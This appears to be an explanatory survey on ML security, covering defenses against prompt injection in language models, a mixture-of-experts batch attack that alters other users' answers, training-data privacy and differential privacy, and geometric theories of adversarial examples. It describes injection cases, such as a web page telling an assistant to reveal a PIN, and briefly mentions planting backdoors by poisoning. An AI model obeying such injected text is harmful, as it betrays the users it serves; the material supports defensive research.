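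Unlike SQL, natural language has no grammar that determines what counts as a command, and assistants sometimes have to act on text they find. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web page with the words "Click here" beside the sports score a user wants. A model that ignored every such phrase would be safer but much less useful.

### Training an order of priority

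Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared language models to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from tools. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, the training example showed the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. This training improved robustness by up to 63%, and the model also became more robust to kinds of attack left out of training. However, it did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to look like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

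Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Start with $R_0$, which contains every possible response, and let $A_i$ contain those that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, in order of priority. The responses still allowed after that role are

$$R_i=R_{i-1}\cap A_i,\quad\text{or simply}\quad R_i=R_{i-1}\ \text{ when no response lies in both.}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. The system message allows only responses without the PIN, and the user's request narrows these to responses in Spanish. None of them would follow the web page's instruction, so the model should ignore that instruction.

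They taught GPT-5-Mini this rule by applying adversarial training to text, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. During training, a second model wrote conflicting low-priority messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them within a fixed number of attempts. A short program then checked whether the response still obeyed the higher-priority instruction.

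Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the model's win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Robustness in conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

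The formula describes what the model should do, and training only makes that more likely. More training data does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Similarly, Mądry's group found that networks trained on one-step attacks learned to resist only those. The priority orders are also coarse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains five levels, found no earlier published method that went beyond three or four.

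### Giving data its own representation

ASIDE, the method of Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, builds the distinction into the model's input. It leaves the vectors of instruction tokens alone and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. In practice, it splits each vector into pairs of numbers and changes every pair in the same way:

$$(a,b)\ \mapsto\ (-b,a).$$

The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, since $a(-b)+ba=0$. The word "forward" therefore enters the network as one vector when it is an instruction and as another when it is data. The surrounding software chooses between them based on the text's source, so an email that imitates a marker is still encoded as data.

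The model still has to learn what the rotation means, so the researchers fine-tuned six open models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions on the same examples and gave them special markers and a prompt that identified the data. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, usually with little change in utility. It also made attacks less successful on average.

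| Test of injected text | Attack success, standard model | Attack success, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks like those in its training set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45% | 36% |

The benefit varied widely between models. On the third test, attack success fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. When users themselves tried to override the system message, ASIDE lowered attack success by about nine percentage points on two tests, by less than three on another, and not at all on a fourth.

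In one experiment, researchers took a trained ASIDE model and gave only the injected words the unrotated vectors normally used for instructions. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often, although the words and the weights were the same. Treating instructions and data alike therefore contributes to prompt injection, at least in models trained to use the distinction.

ASIDE adds no parameters, but developers have to fine-tune each model and know in advance which text is data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues tested only single exchanges with two roles. In a long conversation, the same document may be data at one point and instructions at another. The rotation marks where text came from, but later layers can still process that text as instructions.

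### Attack rates in 2026

Laboratories now report much lower attack success rates than these, but each uses its own tests, so the results cannot be compared between companies. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. A summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included, but warned that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

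However, attackers can try more than once. If each indirect attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 attempts would give an attacker even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which ranks software risks, still placed prompt injection first for language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) notes, however, that there had been few incidents.

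### Limiting what injected text can affect

Designers can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong text, and build the surrounding system to limit the consequences. David C recommends giving a model only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing, a simple form of least privilege that came out of a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would let a stranger use.

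CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is among the best-known designs of this kind. It uses software outside the model to control the flow of instructions and data. For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to Ana. The software can set both steps and the recipient before any model reads the email. The model that then reads it has no access to tools and can return only a date. A malicious supplier can still make that model return the wrong date, but cannot make the assistant send anything to someone else.

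The protection comes from ordinary code, so it does not depend on how often the model makes mistakes. However, the system is less flexible. If the user says "do whatever the supplier asks", the software can't set the steps in advance, because they depend on the untrusted email. Someone also has to write the rules, and users soon tire of approving every exception.

Looser rules restrict an agent less but also protect less. One rule, from Meta, is that unless a person approves, an agent should have at most two of three things in a session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel considers this rule helpful but incomplete, since some attacks need only two of the three. Lists of pre-approved commands have sometimes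 helped attackers, because the commands they needed were already on the list.

### When other people's inputs change the answer

A design can also leave out security far below the level of text. Many large models have mixture-of-experts layers, each a set of smaller networks of which only a few process each token. Providers save money by processing several users' requests in one batch, and some designs limit how many tokens each expert accepts from the batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that, with such a limit, one user's input can change another user's answer.

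With $n$ experts, $k$ of them for each token, and $B$ requests of $T$ tokens each, the limit per expert is

$$B_e=\mathrm{round}\Big(\frac{kC\,BT}{n}\Big).$$

Each expert receives $kBT/n$ tokens on average, and $C$ sets its capacity relative to that average. Suppose two requests have two tokens each, and all four tokens suit the same expert, which has room for two. If the layer assigns places in order, the first request's tokens fill both places, and the second request's tokens go on to the next layer without that expert's processing.

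Hayes and colleagues tested this on Mixtral, an open model in which each token uses two of the eight experts in each layer. They put eight requests of 12 tokens in a batch and set the limit at 38 tokens per expert ($C=1.6$). The last request asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven. The researchers tried random changes to those seven and found a batch that filled one expert and displaced a single token of the last request. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

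The victim's input did not change, so the usual definition of an adversarial example, which requires a perturbation $\delta$, does not cover this failure. That definition assumes a model's answer depends only on the input $x$, but here it also depended on what other users had submitted. A later paper, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), showed that an attacker can use the same kind of dependence to learn another user's prompt.

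Hayes and colleagues describe their experiment as a toy setting. The attacker had to share a batch with the victim, control the order of the requests, and see the model's output scores. Mixtral normally has no limit on its experts, so the researchers had to add one. The attack failed when they raised the limit to half the tokens in the batch, shuffled the requests, or chose experts partly at random. Only removing the limit, or raising it to fit every token in the batch, rules out the attack completely. The limit is therefore a necessary cause of this weakness, and designers use it because it avoids wasting memory and computation.

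## Privacy left out of the design: memorised training data

Ordinary training minimises a model's loss on its examples but doesn't penalise the model for revealing them. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model on patients' records may therefore expose their information to anyone who can query the model. Like a missing threat model, this is a gap in the specification, but it may have nothing to do with adversarial examples, since a privacy attack doesn't need to make the model err.

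### Membership inference and extraction

In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. For the hospital's model, this reveals whether someone was once a patient. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) uses a simple version. The attacker submits a record whose label is known, and guesses that it was in the training set if the model's confidence in that label exceeds a threshold. Half of the records tested come from the training set, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

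Membership inference works because models tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they were trained on. One CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of its training images and 95% of other images correctly. An attacker who guessed that an image was in the training set whenever the network classified it correctly would be right about all the training images but only 5% of the others, for an accuracy of 52.5% on an equal mix. Using the network's confidence raised this to 57.4%.

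An extraction attack recovers the training data itself. For example, an attacker might give a language model the start of a document and see whether it produces the rest word for word. The harm depends on how common the text was in the training data. Reciting a phone number that appeared in one document is a leak, while reciting a city's postcode that appeared in thousands is harmless. Wei and colleagues describe a measure called k-eidetic memorisation, which applies to a string that an attacker can extract although it appears in at most $k$ training examples.

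### When accuracy requires memorisation

Reducing memorisation would reduce leakage, but it can also lower accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and in different settings. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail are rare, so many are represented by only one example in the training set. If the other examples don't help predict that example's label, the learner has to memorise it or guess.

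Memorising a singleton helps if its subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the data, because similar inputs will probably turn up later. It is useless if the example is a freak. The learner can't tell which is the case from one example, so the best policy is to memorise both. Feldman proves that

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times\mathbb{E}\big[\text{singletons the model gets wrong}\big],$$

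where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in training.

Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations, the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and the learner sees $n = 50{,}000$ examples. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that guesses among ten equally common classes gets nine tenths of these wrong, which adds $0.17\times0.9\times0.47$, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest possible error is about 15%, so not memorising raises the error by almost half.

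*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. But Feldman's theorem is about labels, so it justifies only some of the memorisation that attackers exploit. A model may need to memorise that an odd-looking animal is a bird, but that doesn't mean it must be able to reproduce the photograph, and being able to reproduce a stranger's phone number rarely makes it more accurate at other tasks.

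### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the trained model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one example, and let $A$ be a training algorithm that makes some random choices. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

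Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget that shares its symbol, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If $\delta$ is negligible, the definition implies that no membership attack on a single record can be right more than $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ of the time. This ceiling is 52.5% for $\varepsilon=0.1$, 88% for $\varepsilon=2$ and 99.9% for $\varepsilon=7.5$. Real attacks usually fall well short of it, but a large $\varepsilon$ guarantees very little privacy.

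The standard method, DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example in the batch separately.
2. Clip any gradient longer than a bound $C$ down to that length: $\bar g_i=g_i\min(1,\,C/\|g_i\|)$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size $b$. Use the result to update the weights.
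4. Calculate how much of the privacy budget the step has used, and stop training before the total exceeds $\varepsilon$.

Clipping ensures that no example can change the sum by more than $C$, and the noise is large enough to make a change of that size hard to detect. Both steps interfere most with learning from rare examples. An example unlike the rest tends to have a large gradient, which clipping shortens, and few other examples push the weights in the same direction, so the noise obscures its effect more easily. Feldman uses this to explain why private training often reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Li and colleagues warn that privacy methods meant to suppress noise also discard valid but unusual examples.

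### Architectures that suit private training badly

Developers have usually taken an architecture that worked well without privacy and retrained it with DP-SGD. Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020), in *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, argue that this reduces accuracy because ReLU's output has no upper limit. In their MNIST network, activations grew about three times as large under private training as under ordinary training. Larger activations produce larger gradients, so clipping discards more information. Raising the clipping threshold $C$ does not solve the problem, because the added noise increases with $C$.

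They replaced ReLU with a family of bounded functions, the tempered sigmoids:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{s}{1+e^{-Tx}}-o .$$

The scale $s$ limits the size of the output, $T$ sets the steepness and $o$ shifts the curve. With $s=2$, $T=2$ and $o=1$, this is the tanh function, which stays between $-1$ and 1. The table compares the two activations after the researchers tuned the settings for each. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures.

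| Images | Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Not private, ReLU | Private, ReLU | Private, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 99.0% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.7 | 89.4% | 81.9% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.53 | 76.6% | 61.6% | 66.2% |

Replacing ReLU with tanh recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to privacy protection on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and almost a third on CIFAR-10. Without privacy protection, the two functions were about equally accurate on the first two datasets, so a designer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to prefer tanh. The architecture is therefore partly responsible for the loss. But most of the loss on CIFAR-10 remained, even with a privacy budget too large to guarantee much privacy.

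### The cost in a language model

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google language model, the largest open model at the time to be trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Size makes private training harder because every weight receives noise. With $p$ weights, the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical length of

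$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt p}{b}.$$

VaultGemma used $\sigma\approx0.61$ and batches of about 518,000 sequences, which gives noise with a length of about $0.04C$. With batches of 256 and the same $\sigma$, the noise would have a length of about $76C$, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than $C$. The large batches kept the noise manageable, but training took 2,048 specialised chips.

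VaultGemma scored 51.8% on a test of easy science questions, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, scored 71.3%. A version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, scored 51.1%. On trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. The larger loss on trivia fits Feldman's argument, since an obscure fact may appear in only a few documents. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reported average factuality scores on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2.

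To test for extraction, Sinha and colleagues took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if it matched exactly or differed by no more than 10%. They found memorised samples in every non-private Gemma model but detected none in VaultGemma.

The formal guarantee is weaker for repeated text. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The limit for $k$ copies is $k\varepsilon$, so a secret that appeared seven times would have a limit of 14, which is practically no guarantee.

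### Robust models that leak more

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. When Song and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, they identified members correctly 74.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary network. Checking the network's confidence after running PGD on each record raised this to 75.7%. The network classified 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, and this difference in robustness helped reveal which images it had trained on. Leakage also rose with the share of training images they attacked and with the perturbation budget.

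However, models leaked little when they fitted their training data less closely. On Fashion-MNIST, Song and colleagues added a penalty that kept the network's output distributions similar for clean and attacked images. The table uses a max-norm budget of 0.1 and shows results for the more successful of two membership attacks.

| Training | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Membership attack accuracy |
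|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial | 90.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Adversarial, with the penalty | 87.0% | 78.7% | 51.5% |

The network trained with the penalty was more robust and leaked less than the ordinary one, but its accuracy on clean images was five points lower. On a set of face photographs, the penalty also reduced leakage, but the network still leaked more than one trained ordinarily. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental. Their results suggest that much of it comes from overfitting to attacked training images, which better training methods can reduce.

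### Private models that are easier to fool

The evidence on how private training affects robustness is less consistent. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same MNIST network with and without DP-SGD, a differentially private training method. Accuracy on clean images was 96.5% with DP-SGD and 99.1% without it. Under a PGD attack with a max-norm budget of 0.1, the gap widened to almost 20 points, with accuracy at 60.9% with DP-SGD and 80.4% without it. The private network's decision boundaries were also about 15% closer to the images.

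In some settings with very large clipping bounds, the effect reversed and private networks resisted strong FGSM attacks better. This may not be real robustness, because FGSM is a weak attack method. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) warns that private training can make gradients less useful to attackers without making the network safe. It also found that heavy noise combined with large clipping bounds tended to lower robustness.

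*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) nevertheless reports private models that were at least as robust as ordinary ones. Robustness depended heavily on the clipping bound and the learning rate, even among models with the same privacy guarantee. If this result holds, the guarantee alone does not determine how robust a model is. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis of small networks, finds that privacy noise adds a term to a bound on the loss under attack, and that this term grows with the square root of the number of training steps. The higher bound shows that noise could do harm, but not how much it does in practice.

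Adversarial training is difficult to combine with private training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that adversarial training creates altered copies of each example, which make private training much slower and more memory-intensive. The trainer also has to count the use of these copies against the privacy budget.

### The same mathematics applied to pixels

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) used the definition of differential privacy to guarantee robustness. They treat an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or an early layer, runs the network many times and averages the scores. If the noise makes the output $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for every perturbation up to a given size, no such perturbation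 can change the average scores much.

Ignoring $\delta$, an attack can divide the average score of the leading class by at most $e^\varepsilon$ and multiply any other score by at most $e^\varepsilon$. The answer therefore can't change if

$$\text{leading score}>e^{2\varepsilon}\times\text{next highest score}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the leading score must be at least about 2.7 times the next, so scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are safe but 0.7 and 0.3 are not. PixelDP certified 60% accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about nine points.

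PixelDP uses differential privacy to make a network robust, but it does not protect the training data. Song and colleagues identified members of the training set 64.4% of the time in a PixelDP network, compared with 55.9% in an ordinary one. Lecuyer and colleagues had described the use of differential privacy for robustness as "orthogonal" to its use for private training. Private training limits how much changing one training example can affect the model's output, while robustness limits the effect of a small change to the input.

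The lack of a privacy objective is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial vulnerability. A network with random weights has no training data to leak, yet Daniely and Mehalel proved that small perturbations can change its answers. Conversely, a program that stores every training image and gives each new image the label of the closest stored one can be robust if the classes are far apart.

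Leaks of training data and adversarial examples share an origin in design. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, classify the leaks as failures of confidentiality and adversarial examples as failures of integrity. They note that the usual guarantees of learning theory cover only the expected loss and so rule out neither failure.

The failures overlap in memorised wrong labels, for example, because a strict privacy limit prevents a network from reliably fitting an isolated wrong label. But such a limit does little about fragile cues that thousands of training images share, because removing any one image leaves the cue in place. It also offers little protection against poisoning by many examples at once. A limit of $\varepsilon=2$ per document would become $\varepsilon=500$ for the group of roughly 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

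## High-dimensional geometry: the view that no such flaw is the root cause

Better engineering could in principle correct opacity, bad training data and careless design, but on the geometric view this would not make networks robust. An image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where even a tiny set of misclassified images can lie close to almost every other point. The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues already relied on dimension, because their attack gets stronger as the number of input dimensions grows. Later researchers tried to prove that every classifier must be vulnerable, whatever its architecture or training.

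### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The network must classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million random points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet PGD found errors on the spheres themselves. Points on the inner sphere were on average only 0.18 from an error, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

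The reason is a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in $n$ dimensions a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, or 0.045 when $n=500$. Nearly all points on the sphere therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions it starts at about 0.10, which is also roughly how far the average point is from the cap. For an error rate $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

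$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three different architectures, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to the limit. In this problem, a model that is already close to the limit can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

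This does not explain why a network makes any errors on such an easy problem. One of the three architectures, which squares its hidden activations, gives a clue. It assigns a point to the inner sphere if

$$\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2<1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, more than half of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but 20 million random points exposed no error. A random point has its length spread over all the coordinates, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards the coordinates with bad coefficients. With 50 million examples the same network learned a perfect solution. With a million, even a network that started out perfect had adversarial examples after 1,000 more training steps, because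 those steps lowered the average loss at the expense of rare points.

So training produced the errors, and geometry placed them close to almost every point. High dimension alone was not sufficient. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point out in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) that a classifier can solve the problem robustly by measuring each point's distance from the centre. If it puts the boundary at 1.15, no change smaller than 0.15 can fool it, in any number of dimensions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is almost perfectly robust on the spheres after training on a modest number of examples.

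### What the theorems assume about images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which makes each image a point in a cube. Take any classifier that gives every point in the cube a label, and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a misclassified point with probability at least

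$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here $U$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, relative to a uniform distribution. If every pixel is independent random noise, $U$ is 1, and a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon=1$ is enough to make at least 99.97% of images vulnerable.

Photographs are very different from noise. If the images in a CIFAR-10 class evenly covered only half the range of each of their 3,072 pixel values, $U$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 18. A max-norm change of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. For the max norm itself, this formula guarantees nothing at a budget of 8/255 even if $U=1$, and Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not strengthen the guarantee much in general.

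Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether dimension matters by itself. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles the image's Euclidean length. They proved that the perturbations the best possible classifier can withstand also double in length, so its robustness relative to the image's length stays the same. In their experiments, networks were far easier to attack on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 pixels, although the two have almost the same number of dimensions. They attribute the difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images and conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

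Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption. They suppose that nature produces an image by drawing $d$ hidden numbers from a standard normal distribution and feeding them to a smooth function with Lipschitz constant $L$. If no class covers more than half of the images, the share that lie within a distance $\eta$ of an image with a different label is at least

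$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

At $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. If $L=1$ and images have typical length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of hidden numbers, the required change is 20% of an image's length when $d=100$ and 2% when $d=10{,}000$.

This theorem applies to any way of labelling images, including the correct one. Some of the nearby images therefore really belong to another class, and moving to one of them does not produce an adversarial example. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small perturbations do not fool people, a smooth function of very many hidden numbers cannot be a good model of natural images.

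Using a trained image generator that takes 100 numbers as input, they also estimated that for CIFAR-10, a change of at most 10% of the image's length is enough to alter any classifier's answer on a quarter of the images. A change of 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary network on a quarter of the images, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. These limits therefore do not explain most of the fragility of real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly says that bounds for spheres alone probably do not explain practical adversarial examples.

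### Room for a robust classifier

The main reply to the geometric view is that robust image classifiers already exist, because people recognise objects with few errors and seem not to be fooled by small perturbations. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) supports this reply with measurements of the max-norm distance between each image and the nearest training image with a different label. It compares the smallest such distance, after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images, with the usual perturbation budget.

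| Images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

If any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a robust classifier exists for every budget below $r$. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An image moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so its classification stays the same. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these images. This argument does not apply to the problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues,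 because its classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues measured samples, and they acknowledge that the full classes might be closer together. Images are also easy to separate in the max norm, since two are at least 0.2 apart if any one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. With random labels, the classes would be just as well separated, provided there were no near-duplicates. A robust classifier would exist for those labels too, but it could not have learned anything useful about new images.

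The measurements therefore refute the claim that no robust classifier can exist for these data sets, but not the claim that one is hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist even when no algorithm can reliably learn one from the training examples. For any number of training examples, there are families of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy is easy to learn. Yet any algorithm trained on that many examples has an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family.

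Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest a failure to generalise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 93% accurate on attacked training images but only 43.5% accurate on attacked test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN. Dropout did not help standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

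### The inputs a network calls a cat

Most of these arguments concern the dimension of the input space or of the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at the inputs that a trained network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D:\ p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

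where $D$ is the number of input values and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to the class.

To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises $\ln p(c\mid x)$, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. After collecting up to a million samples, they estimate the dimension with the participation ratio,

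$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is $k$.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even when the "class" was a string of random letters.

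Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks assign exponentially many images to a class that people would not. They propose that this is the origin of adversarial examples, because a region that fills almost the whole space comes close to every image. To make the idea precise, they model the region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

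$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6, so two random images are $D/6$ apart in squared distance, or 512 for CIFAR-10. A large ellipsoid can make up the difference in the $d$ directions it covers, which leaves only the other $D-d$. The second term applies when the ellipsoid is too small to reach far enough.

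In the simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Even 50 is well beyond an attacker's reach, since a max-norm change of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3. The model gives the right trend but does not explain why real networks fail under such small changes.

The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to above 70%. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its perceptual manifolds tended to be, and the farther random images were from them. Salvatore and colleagues' plots show this clearly, but they report no correlation coefficient. A smaller group of ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. Nearly all samples looked like noise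 to a person, except for some from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

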